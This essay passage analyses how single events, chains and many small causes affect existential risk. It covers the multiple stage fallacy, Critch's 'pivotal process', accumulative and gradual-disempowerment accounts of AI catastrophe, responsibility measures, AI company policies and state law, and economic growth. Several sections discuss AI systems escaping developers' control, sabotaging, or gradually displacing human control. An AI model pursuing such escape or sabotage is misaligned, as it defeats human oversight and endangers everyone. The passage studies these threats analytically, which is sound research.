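An event can also affect the outcome by several routes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of traffic restrictions in a pandemic, which slow the spread of the disease but might also slow research on a treatment. Suppose the restrictions lower the chance that the outbreak becomes a global catastrophe from 50% to 40%, but the delay to research raises the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone from 2% to 2.5%. The two effects cancel, so the probability of extinction is 1% with or without the restrictions. Someone who counted only the slower spread would conclude that the restrictions cut the probability by a fifth, to 0.8%.

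Routes can also reinforce each other. A regional war might hinder international cooperation and so weaken prevention, response and resilience together. If it made each of the three stages to extinction 20% more likely, the risk of extinction would rise by about 73%, because 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 is about 1.73. Adding the three increases would give only 60%.

An event in a causal chain has less effect on the next event if something else would have produced that next event anyway. Capoccia and Kelemen discuss a possible example from the European Union's acquisition of something close to a constitution. In 1963 and 1964, the European Court of Justice ruled that individuals could rely on European law in national courts and that European law took priority over conflicting national laws. The later development of the system depended on these rulings, but the court might well have made them later if it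 had not made them then, because it had a lasting interest in extending its power and a steady flow of cases.

The other step was a provision in the 1958 Treaty of Rome that allowed national courts to refer questions about European law to the European court. A low-level German customs official had suggested it, and the negotiators might easily have left it out. Capoccia and Kelemen consider the provision a clear critical juncture but doubt that the rulings were one. If the court had, say, an 80% chance of making equivalent rulings within a few years, the link effect of the original rulings was 0.2 instead of 1, plus any effect of the delay. An event can even do harm by preventing a better substitute.

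### The multiple stage fallacy

Most of these corrections make a chain look weaker. Someone determined to dismiss an argument can go further and divide it into so many steps that its conclusion seems very unlikely. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky says people make this mistake when they list the stages leading to an event, give each a probability and multiply them together. His main example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination.

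Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* sets out the calculation. Silver listed six stages, from an initial free-for-all to a contest at the party convention, and gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each. Multiplying 0.5 by itself for six stages gives about 0.016, or about 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put the chance at 75%.

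Silver's 2% wasn't necessarily unreasonable when he published it, since unlikely things do happen. According to Arbital, his mistake was in the later stages. The probability for each stage should assume that the candidate has passed all the earlier stages, and a Trump who had already won four stages was probably much stronger than the Trump Silver had in mind. If we keep 50% for the first stage but raise the others to 60%, 70%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the product is about 11% instead of 2%.

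Early success can also cause later success. According to the Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose*, by January 2016 Trump had lasted long enough for the nomination rules to favour him. Some stages may also turn out to be unnecessary. Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that the convention fight Silver expected never happened.

Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use the method at all, and *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) claims that it gives systematically low answers. Multiplying the probabilities is mathematically valid if each one properly assumes the earlier stages, so the fault must lie in how people choose the numbers. Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defends the practice after Yudkowsky criticised his estimate for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman says he wanted cryonics to work, decided beforehand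 how likely it would have to be for him to sign up, and would have signed up if his estimate had been high enough. He thinks listing the steps makes people consider each one and protects against overoptimistic plans.

Kaufman's argument is more convincing, at least for chains of indirect effects. People who propose such chains rarely doubt the steps too much, and the steps have to be listed before anyone can find the weakest one. But his opponents are right that estimates tend toward the middle of the range. Someone who is reluctant to rate anything above 0.8 will give ten practically certain steps a combined probability of about 0.11.

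*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite trick, which is to list many alternative ways for something to happen. If someone names ten independent routes to a disaster and gives each a 10% chance, the chance that at least one of them leads there is 65%. Most readers would hesitate over a 65% estimate stated directly, but may accept each 10% without much thought.

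The same circumstances may strengthen several links at once, so multiplying average link effects can misstate the effect of the whole chain. Suppose that the four link effects of 0.1 in the chain are averages, and that relations between the major powers are tense in half of all possible worlds. Each link effect is 0.2 in the tense worlds and zero in the calm ones. The average effect of the whole chain is then half of 0.2⁴, or 0.0008, which is eight times the product of the four averages. One should therefore estimate a chain's effect within each situation before averaging over situations.

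It also helps to estimate the same link with and without its intermediate steps, because dividing a link into smaller ones can't change its real effect. If someone thinks that a recession raises the chance of war by 0.05, then divides the link into four steps and gets 0.0001, at least one of the estimates is wrong. The estimates for the steps may be too low, the four steps may leave out other routes from recession to war, or the original 0.05 may have been a careless guess.

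### Causes and signs

Estimates of the links in a causal chain often come from records of how frequently one event follows another, which don't show whether the first event causes the second or is only a sign of it. Suppose two countries have an even chance of being secretly hostile to each other, and that recalling an ambassador has no effect in itself. If the countries are hostile, there is an 80% chance that one will recall its ambassador and a 20% chance of war. If they aren't, the chances are 20% and 2%.

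A historian who studied many such pairs would find war in about 16% of cases with a recall and 6% of those without one. The true link effect is zero, although the difference makes it look like 0.1. A recall helps predict war, but if both governments adopted a rule against recalling ambassadors, war would be exactly as common as before.

The chain rule therefore has to use counterfactual probabilities instead of ordinary conditional ones, as Greaves does in her definition of existential catastrophe. If a recall also caused offence that raised the chance of war by 0.01, only that 0.01 would belong in the chain.

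News can still change the outcome if people act on it. Suppose astronomers had put the chance of a deadly asteroid strike this century at one in a million, and then discovered an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting the Earth and killing everyone. Their estimate of the risk would rise to about 50%, even though the asteroid was already on its course. If the discovery gave engineers enough time for a mission with an 80% chance of deflecting it, the probability of extinction would be 10% instead of the 50% it would have been without the discovery. The discovery would therefore have raised humanity's chance of survival by 40 percentage points, despite being terrible news.

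## Catastrophes and rescues with many contributing causes

Multiplying the effects of each link works for a chain in which one event leads to the next, but many outcomes have thousands of causes acting side by side. Carbon dioxide emissions together largely decide how warm the Earth becomes, but no single tonne does. Every tonne therefore fails the strict test, which requires an event to change what decides the outcome. If humanity could be lost or saved by many small causes in the same way, someone who looked only for pivotal events might find none worth causing or preventing.

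### Rescue by many actors

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, proposed the term "pivotal process" for a rescue of this kind. He agrees that humanity is on a dangerous path and needs a large change of course, but he objects to getting the whole change from one company, government or AI system.

Critch's example is a defence against AI systems that escape their developers' control, made up of devices that destroy computer hardware with an electromagnetic pulse. If one company built this defence and imposed it on the world, that would be a pivotal act. If some organisations designed the devices, others built them, and several states installed them on their own territory, the same protection would come from a pivotal process. He thinks humanity should have such devices for emergencies, but he doesn't want the companies building AGI to plan them.

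Critch is answering an argument he says he has heard from dozens of people. They say the first group to build a safe AGI must use it to shut down every other project by force, because one of those projects would eventually build an unsafe AGI. Critch accepts that an unsafe AGI could kill everyone and that somebody will probably build one if the world allows it, but he denies that the first group has to prevent this alone. He thinks a company will probably develop AI abilities that surprise people well before AGI, and could demonstrate them to neutral outsiders who would then help regulate the technology.

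Critch also thinks the intention does harm even if nobody acts on it. Employees change jobs, so rivals will learn that a company plans to sabotage their hardware, and they will be afraid and hurry to finish first. The company also has to hire people who can tolerate treating everyone else as an adversary, and he expects such people to distrust one another as the team grows. Once the team has a powerful system, its members will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them.

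These harms occur whether or not the plan works. Suppose a company's plan has a 10% chance of success, and success would raise humanity's chance of survival by 40 percentage points. The plan then raises the expected chance of survival by four points. If it also frightens rivals into cutting corners, and this lowers the chance of survival by five points, the plan does more harm than good even though the act itself would be pivotal. But Critch's account of how rivals would react is a prediction, and nobody has measured how large the effect would be.

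The main reply is that a process may take longer than humanity has. One of Critch's critics expects an AGI to destroy the world within a few years of the first group learning how to build one, unless someone completes a pivotal act or process before then. Careful projects will already be slower than careless ones, so any extra step could make them finish too late. The critic compares a ban on acting alone to the US Food and Drug Administration's blocking of COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic. Blocking the tests prevented some harm from bad ones, but the lack of testing caused much more. Similarly, a rule against pivotal acts might make each careful project less likely to cause a disaster while making a disaster more likely overall.

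The critic would still choose a process if it were the option most likely to succeed, and Critch doesn't claim that humanity will manage one. They disagree mostly about how much time there is and how well states and companies can cooperate. Cooperation matters a great deal if a process needs everyone to take part. Suppose the defence would raise the chance of survival by 40 percentage points, but only if all ten states with large computing industries install it, and each state decides independently.

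| Chance that each state installs it | Chance that all ten do | Effect of one state's decision on the chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.08 points |
| 90% | 35% | 15 points |
| 99% | 90% | 37 points |

A state's decision to join adds very little if the other nine are undecided, and almost the full 40 points if they are nearly certain to join. An agreement that raised every state's chance of joining from 50% to 90% would add about 14 points, although beforehand none of the ten decisions would have added even a tenth of a point. So people who want a process to be pivotal should probably put much of their effort into agreements that make each participant confident that the others will join.

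### Does safety come in large steps?

A similar argument took place under Raymond Arnold's post about the meaning of "pivotal act". The participant who wanted to drop the term and compared AI with nuclear plants challenged the others to name any pivotal acts in the last three billion years. He admitted that heroics sometimes work, and that commandos could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room. But he expected most safety to come from many smaller precautions.

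For AI, he suggested looking for forces that push steadily in a good direction, such as profit, culture and the usefulness of alignment tools. Developers might adopt some of these tools simply because aligned systems perform better. He didn't expect this incentive to be enough by itself, but he thought such forces could become strong enough to change humanity's course without any event that people would recognise as important at the time.

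Rob Bensinger disagreed. He argued that AGI is new in world history, so what usually happens in complex systems is weak evidence about it. Someone who relies on the usual pattern will get no warning when a case is an exception. Bensinger saw no smooth path from 2022 to a very good future without major deliberate actions. His opponent thought this combined two claims: that no smooth path exists, which he found highly implausible, and that humanity won't follow one without significant effort, which he found plausible.

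The historical challenge is weaker than it looks because the relevant record is less than a century long. For nearly all of those three billion years, no creature could have destroyed the world or deliberately saved it. The comparison with nuclear plants is also imperfect, because engineers have added precautions after accidents that left most of the world unharmed, whereas the first serious failure of an AGI might leave nobody to learn from it. The novelty of the situation makes the past a poor guide to whether rescue will come in one step, but doesn't show that it has to.

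Arnold took a position between them. He thought many plans sound somewhat helpful but wouldn't get humanity out of danger even if people carried out all of them, though he allowed that a group of plans might succeed where no single plan could. It seems right to ask supporters of a proposed pivotal process to describe the safe situation that all the small contributions would produce, without requiring them to name a decisive act.

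### Damage that builds up

Disasters may also lack a single cause. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause one. Under the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. She finds this view in Ord, who treats a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than several events that are disastrous only in combination. Under her accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

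She explains the difference using systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disturbance, such as an error in one AI model, starts somewhere and spreads through connections, much as the failure of one power station can spread through a grid. Feedback may then amplify it, as when a government increases surveillance, provokes resistance, and responds with more surveillance. Finally, the system may reach a threshold, after which even a small shock changes it abruptly.

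In the decisive case, one superintelligence starts the disturbance and reaches every important system, and nothing can restrain it. In the accumulative case, many AI systems each damage a few sectors, and the damage combines where those sectors depend on one another.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Faked videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into home networks through internet-connected mirrors and refrigerators, and small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Humanity could survive any one of these problems alone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Distrust prevents people from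 restoring order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars while governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate.

The world's fragility, which no single event produced, decides whether the cyberattack leads to catastrophe. In a healthier world, engineers would have restored the power and society would have recovered. But if the world had become so fragile that the attack caused a catastrophe, a severe storm or a financial panic might have had the same result a year later. In that case, the attack made little difference in the long run and was not pivotal.

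This makes Kasirzadeh's disagreement with Ord smaller than it seems. Ord describes the catastrophe itself, and a slow decline could still pass a moment after which recovery was impossible, even if nobody noticed. Her claim is about the causes leading to that moment. These claims are compatible, because a decisive moment can have many causes, none of them decisive alone.

The weakest part of the scenario is its ending. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before, yet humanity survived and recovered. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 quickly turned from a regional health crisis into a global one. The pandemic shows how fast trouble can spread, but economies and supply chains largely recovered from it. If survivors rebuilt three centuries after a collapse, it would have been horrific but not existential, and her scenario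 gives little reason to think they couldn't rebuild.

Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers don't yet know how different feedback loops interact, or which signs would show that a system is close to its threshold. She recommends simulations, along with separate bodies that monitor different sectors and share their findings, as financial regulators do when watching for risks to the whole banking system. She prefers central control of advanced AI development as the response to the decisive hypothesis. A government that believed only in that hypothesis might therefore guard the largest AI projects well but miss risks accumulating elsewhere.

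### Losing influence without a crisis

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route to catastrophe that involves no final shock. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people deliberately influence them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work and thought to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always held. For over a century, about 60% of US economic output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output.

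If AI did most of the work, money would stop flowing mainly to workers, and businesses would have less reason to produce what people want. Governments could also come to depend less on their citizens. States that live on oil revenue already depend on them less than states that tax them do, and a government that lived on taxes from AI companies might come to resemble an oil state. Human soldiers and police officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but a government with automated forces wouldn't need to worry about that. Even brutal rulers in the past needed people, and regimes that failed to meet basic needs eventually fell. Kulveit and colleagues think people's loss of influence could be permanent because AI would remove rulers' need for them.

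Humanity could gradually lose control to AI without anyone planning it and without AI systems seeking power together. A company that insists on human oversight may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a state that relies on human officials may fall behind its rivals. Each decision to automate can be sensible for the people who make it and have almost no effect on humanity's future by itself. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as having no single agent and no single defining event. It recommends managing much of the risk late in the process, by controlling how AI enters society and making sure people's basic needs are met.

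Attempts to protect one system may weaken another. If a government taxes AI companies and distributes the money, it replaces lost wages but leaves citizens dependent on a state that no longer relies on them. Companies can also spend their profits from automation on lobbying and changing public opinion.

How bad the result would be depends on how far the process goes. In the milder version, people stay rich but lose control over what the economy and the state are for. In the worse one, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them, and this could end in extinction. The milder version would count as an existential catastrophe only if the loss of control were permanent and deprived humanity of most of its potential. A comfortable life might make it hard to see that this had happened.

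These arguments are all based on incentives, and there is little direct evidence that the full process would happen. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both include only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, they describe societies sliding towards disaster with no serious opposition, as if technology developed by itself and people simply adapted. Social scientists would expect protest movements, political conflict and governments that change course.

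Jedlička argues more broadly that people respond to what they believe is happening. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Similarly, the expectation that AI will soon take over could cause a sudden upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before any AI is able to take over. The upheaval could stop a gradual decline or make it worse, and either way a path that looked smooth would include an abrupt change.

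The criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues ask directly whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process, and they give reasons to think that resistance might fail. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries. But neither they nor Jedlička estimate how strong resistance would be compared with the pressures the two works describe, and that comparison determines whether the slide continues. Until someone does, these accounts show that humanity could be lost without a pivotal event, but not how likely that is.

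### Giving credit to one contributor

When many causes produce an outcome together, we need some way to judge each of them. The ordinary counterfactual test, whether the outcome would have happened without that cause, can give an absurd answer. If a candidate wins an election by eleven votes to none, any one voter could have switched without changing the result, so by this test none of the eleven made a difference.

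Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose asking how close each voter came to being decisive. Let k be the smallest number of other changes that would have made the result depend on this one vote. The voter's degree of responsibility is then

1 / (k + 1)

In a 6–5 election, any of the six winning voters could have reversed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. In an 11–0 election, five others would have to switch first, so k is 5 and each has 1/6. At 1001–0, each has 1/501. Someone who voted for the loser has 0, because that vote wasn't a cause of the victory.

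The measure also applies to catastrophes. Suppose a blackout leads to collapse if at least three of Kasirzadeh's five problems are present, and all five are present. Solving only one would not prevent the collapse, because four would remain. A given problem would be decisive only if two of the others were absent, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/3. Solving any three would prevent the collapse.

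These numbers can add up to more than one, so they aren't shares of the credit. The eleven voters have 1/6 each, for a total of almost two, and the six voters on the winning side of the close election have 1 each, for a total of six. The result also depends on how control is divided. In an example from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), one person casts eight of the eleven votes and another casts three. The first has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the second 1/2, because the second becomes decisive if the first splits the eight votes evenly. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), the measure roughly matches how people assign responsibility, although that doesn't make it a good guide to spending money.

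Assigning a degree of responsibility also assumes that we know everything relevant about what happened. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility someone could expect to have, given what they knew or should have known beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one rifle holds live bullets, and none of the marksmen knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. The definition leaves out people's intentions and alternatives, and Chockler and Halpern accept that both are needed for a moral judgement.

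A funder can't learn from either measure how much an action will change the chance of an outcome. Suppose you are one of eleven voters, and each of the others is equally likely to vote either way. Your vote decides the result if they split 5–5, which has about a 25% chance of happening. If each of them instead has a 90% chance of supporting your candidate, the chance of a 5–5 split falls to about 0.15%. The typical result is then 10–1, which gives you a degree of responsibility of 1/5, more than a hundred times your actual effect on the candidate's chances. Degrees of responsibility are useful for dividing credit or blame afterwards, but the change in probability is still the right measure for deciding what to do.

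Rounding that change down to zero would be a mistake. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit warned against ignoring small chances and small effects, especially when many people face the same choice. In one of his examples, many wounded men lie thirsty in a desert, and the same number of people each have a pint of water they can pour into a cart to be shared among the men. One pint adds so little to each man's drink that he wouldn't notice it. If everyone kept their pint for this reason, the men would get nothing.

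So a class of causes can be pivotal when no member of it is. Companies' decisions to automate might together end human control of the future, although no single company's decision would come close. A law covering all of those companies could pass the strict test. The applicant with the paper on self-driving trucks could place it in the class of everything that affects world growth, but that wouldn't make the paper's own contribution any larger. If ten thousand similar projects together raised the chance of survival by ten percentage points, each would add a thousandth of a point on average. A funder who can influence only one of them should compare that thousandth of a point with what else the money could buy.

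### How policies and laws draw the line

Companies and legislators have had to decide how direct a cause must be to count. Their rules mostly concern catastrophes much smaller than existential ones, but the problem of many contributing causes is the same.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the AI company's voluntary rules for managing severe risks, took effect on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). It covered large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths, that was "directly caused by an AI model and wouldn't have occurred without it". Both conditions are strict. If a terrorist could have got the same help from either of two companies' models, removing one model would not have prevented the attack, so neither would meet the second condition.

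Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, criticises this wording for leaving out two kinds of case. Models that are safe individually might be dangerous in combination, or when people build them into larger systems. A model might also contribute indirectly, for example if an advanced model sets off an international arms race that makes conflict more likely. She suggests tools for tracing complex causal chains but admits that predicting remote effects over long periods would be enormously difficult. That difficulty is also the best defence of the original wording, because a company can test what its model does much more easily than how governments will react.

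The policy has since changed. By version 2.2, in May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists, among other dangers, sabotage by an AI system that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". This wording is close to the strict test and covers an indirect cause, as long as the change in the odds is large and permanent.

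The newer policy also treats safety as depending on many developers. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace. The policy therefore separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic may be right about the effect of one company pausing. But if every company reasons this way, none will pause, even if they would all be safer pausing together. The policy partly addresses this with commitments that apply when Anthropic can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. Like the ten states, companies with such commitments need a way to become confident that the others will act too.

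California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has a looser causal standard. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. A model can contribute materially without being the only cause or the last one. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts this with the narrower standard in New York's proposed RAISE Act, which required harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did.

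SB 53 is stricter about the harm itself, because the deaths or damage must come from a single incident, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. A cyberattack in which a model played only a part could qualify, but a slow loss of human influence over the economy would not, even if it eventually affected everyone alive.

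## Chains that run through economic growth

The applicant with the truck paper assumes that slower economic growth would make humanity less likely to survive, but the opposite may be true. Some economists argue that growth shortens the most dangerous period of human history, while Yudkowsky once argued that a long recession might give AI safety research time to catch up. These arguments mainly concern different kinds of danger, so an assessor has to know which kind a change in growth would affect.

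### State risks and step risks

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk grows with the time humanity spends in some condition. For example, as long as large nuclear arsenals exist, every year brings some chance of nuclear war. A step risk comes with a transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligent AI, and people face it once, whether early or late. Faster growth reduces the total state risk if it gets humanity out of the dangerous condition sooner. It changes a step risk only if it leaves people better or worse prepared for the transition.

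Suppose the world faces a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe each year. Superintelligence would end this risk, but creating it has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Creating it ten years sooner avoids about one percentage point of the existing risk. But if rushing raises the risk of the transition from 10% to 12%, humanity is worse off. Its chance of surviving is 88% if it rushes, compared with about 89% if it waits, since it must then survive both the ten years and the transition (0.99 × 0.90).

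*Superintelligence 27*, part of a reading group's guide to Bostrom's book, reports that he judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI. This is a large part of why he considered fast progress in computer hardware undesirable. The guide also includes a doubt from Kenzi Amodei, based on the Great Filter, the unknown obstacle that might explain why we see no other civilisations in space. AI doesn't fit well as that obstacle, because an AI that destroyed its makers could itself spread through space. The obstacle might therefore be one of the dangers Bostrom thought small.

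### The case that growth makes humanity safer

In *Existential risk and growth* (2020), the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that existential risk follows an inverted U, rising as dangerous technologies appear and falling once people are rich enough to pay for safety. On this view, faster growth gets humanity past the peak sooner.

He later rebuilt the argument with another economist, Philip Trammell. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with a world in which the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per year, depends only on the level of technology. If A is that level, δ(A) the hazard rate and Ȧ the speed at which technology advances, the probability of long-term survival is

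S = e^(−X), where X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

The cumulative risk, X, is the danger at each level of technology multiplied by the time humanity spends at that level, summed over all levels. Moving through every level twice as fast therefore halves X.

If X is infinite, a catastrophe is certain eventually, and a temporary burst of growth does not change that. If X is finite, any acceleration lowers it. Stopping growth permanently makes X infinite unless the present is perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its 1924 condition. The hazard rate might fall at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions of the century a catastrophe would presumably be inevitable.

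In this model, a higher peak in the risk curve makes it more valuable to speed up growth and pass the peak quickly. One commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspected instead that speeding up would be a mistake if the peak were high enough. The commenter would be right if people could use the time before the peak to lower it.

So far the argument gives no reason to expect the danger ever to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner supply one by adding a planner who can give up consumption to buy safety. The hazard rate becomes

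δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in their simulation |
|---|---|---|
| A | Level of technology, which is also the most people could consume | Grows by 2% a year |
| x | Fraction of possible consumption that people actually consume | The planner chooses it |
| δ̄ | Overall scale of the danger | 0.00012 |
| α | How fast danger rises with technology if x stays the same | 1 |
| β | How strongly giving up consumption reduces danger | 2 |

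With these values, doubling technology doubles the danger if people consume all they can both before and after. If they keep their old level of consumption and spend the whole gain on safety, x and the danger both halve. The danger falls only because β is larger than α. Otherwise, people could lower the danger only by consuming less and less.

Richer people buy more safety because extra consumption is worth less to them and they have a better future to lose. The planner therefore spends nothing on safety at first, while the hazard rate climbs, and later spends enough to bring it down. Long-term survival is possible only if the rate falls fast enough, which requires another parameter, γ, to be greater than 1. This parameter measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to keep its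 total over time finite.

How far the risk eventually falls matters, as well as whether it falls. *Book review*, a LessWrong discussion of Aschenbrenner's argument, gives the example of a yearly risk of nuclear war that rises briefly from 0.2% to 0.8% and then drops to 0.05%, or even to zero. At a steady 0.05% a year, the cumulative chance of a war would still reach 50% in about 1,400 years, while at zero it would stop growing.

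Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ at 1.5 in their simulation and today's hazard rate at about 0.1% a year, a widely cited figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. In the simulation, the hazard rate starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity's chance of survival from now on is about 65%. If technology jumps by 22% today, which is ten years' worth of growth, the chance of survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points.

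Spending patterns give some support to the idea that richer societies buy more safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points to health's growing share of spending and to a sharp rise in research on alternative energy. But people who buy health care mostly protect themselves, whereas someone who pays to prevent extinction gets almost none of the benefit. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the sacrifice, partly because it leaves out consumption people forgo under safety regulations.

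### Where the argument fails

Growth may speed up dangerous technologies more than protective ones. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, the hazard rate is the level of technology, (1 + t)^k, multiplied by a safety factor, (1 + t)^−2, which falls over time regardless of how fast technology grows. If k is 0.5, the cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If k is 1.5, technology grows faster but safety doesn't improve any faster, so the cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

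The planner is also a strong assumption. Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, objected in a 2019 forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, that fear of conquest or of losing a competitive advantage can drive spending on war and dangerous technology however rich people are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could shrink or even reverse the benefit of growth, and note that Shulman and Elliott Thornley consider present policy far from optimal. According to the abstract of Aschenbrenner's earlier paper, catastrophe may be unavoidable in its model if risk grows strongly with the scale of the economy and the returns to research diminish rapidly.

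*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a future in which nobody takes the precautions that the planner would. If powerful AI systems' values become fixed before anyone realises that consumption raises the risk of extinction, the danger may keep growing with the economy. In one version of the model, the hazard rate rises with the logarithm of consumption, so exponential growth adds only a constant amount to it each year, but even that slow rise would eventually make extinction certain.

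The timescale is a problem for anyone who expects AI to determine soon whether humanity survives. A participant in the *Existential risk and economic growth* thread pointed out that Aschenbrenner's graphs span hundreds of years, while most discussions of AI risk concern the next 20 to 100. Over the first hundred years of one graph, faster growth seemed to raise the risk of extinction, and civilisation would have to survive that period to benefit from the later gain.

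Speed may also be dangerous in itself. To allow for this, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard rate by Ȧ^ζ, where ζ measures how much a faster pace adds to the danger in a given year. If nobody changes their safety policy, doubling the pace has the following effects.

| ζ | Danger per year | Total danger from the same developments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Halved |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as high | 0.71 times as high |
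| 1 | Doubled | Unchanged |
| 2 | Four times as high | Doubled |

If laboratories run twice as many risky experiments each year and each experiment is as dangerous as before, ζ is 1. The total risk stays the same, but people face it sooner. If hurried experiments are more dangerous, perhaps because regulators can't keep up, ζ is greater than 1. A planner who responds to the extra danger can make speed safer than the table indicates, partly because one safety measure in the model can cover many experiments at once. That is realistic for testing wastewater for new diseases, but not for protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy.

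The revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is usually positive and may well be high, though not necessarily unlimited. When danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, faster growth adds to the risk of each transition, so the safest rate can be finite (passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026).

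2PM nevertheless treats the paper as an argument against pauses, and *AI acceleration*, from Faster, please!, draws on the 2024 version to suggest that slowing AI may be the biggest risk. Both go too far, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner say explicitly that they aren't arguing against regulating risky technologies, and in their model growth lowers risk largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. Their result is also about speeding up all technology, so it doesn't show what would happen if governments slowed only AI.

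### The case for slower growth

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, described a race between friendly AI (FAI), which would have goals that are good for humanity, and unfriendly AI. He thought friendly AI would require a long series of insights, each building on the last, so adding researchers would speed it up only a little. Unfriendly AI seemed easier to assemble from pieces that many people had made at the same time, and more likely to benefit from computing power. Economic growth adds researchers and computers but not time, so on this view it would speed up unfriendly AI more than friendly AI. Yudkowsky would have preferred unfriendly AI to be due in 2055 rather than 2035.

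He wanted to know whether a good person should take or avoid opportunities to help the world economy when they came up. He wasn't proposing that anyone cause a recession, which he expected would have a very small effect for the effort and often be risky.

Katja Grace, another writer on AI risk, replied in *Economic growth and parallelization of work* that growth should have the opposite effect. If people become more productive and the population stays about the same, each researcher gets more done in a career. One person can follow a line of thought that would otherwise have passed through several people, each starting out ignorant. Robotic cars, for instance, would free researchers from driving. Growth would be more like slowing time down than speeding it up. Her reply weakens the argument about researchers but doesn't address the one about computing power. If growth also brings AI twenty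 years earlier, saving an hour of driving each day would do little to make up for the lost time.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought in 2013 that the argument relied on a long list of claims, each with at most an even chance of being true. He put the probability that all of them were true below 1%. Yudkowsky replied with an early version of his complaint about the multiple stage fallacy.

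One participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post doubted that the growth rate was the right thing to look at, because research is such a small part of the world economy that other influences can easily outweigh the effect of growth on it. A cold war between the United States and China, for example, would slow growth but greatly speed up research with military uses. Yudkowsky agreed that research was small enough for this to happen. Others added that high growth with peace would be much safer than low growth with war, and that one can't change growth while holding everything else equal, because it sums up nearly all human activity. Two recessions of the same depth could therefore affect AI in opposite ways, depending on what caused them.

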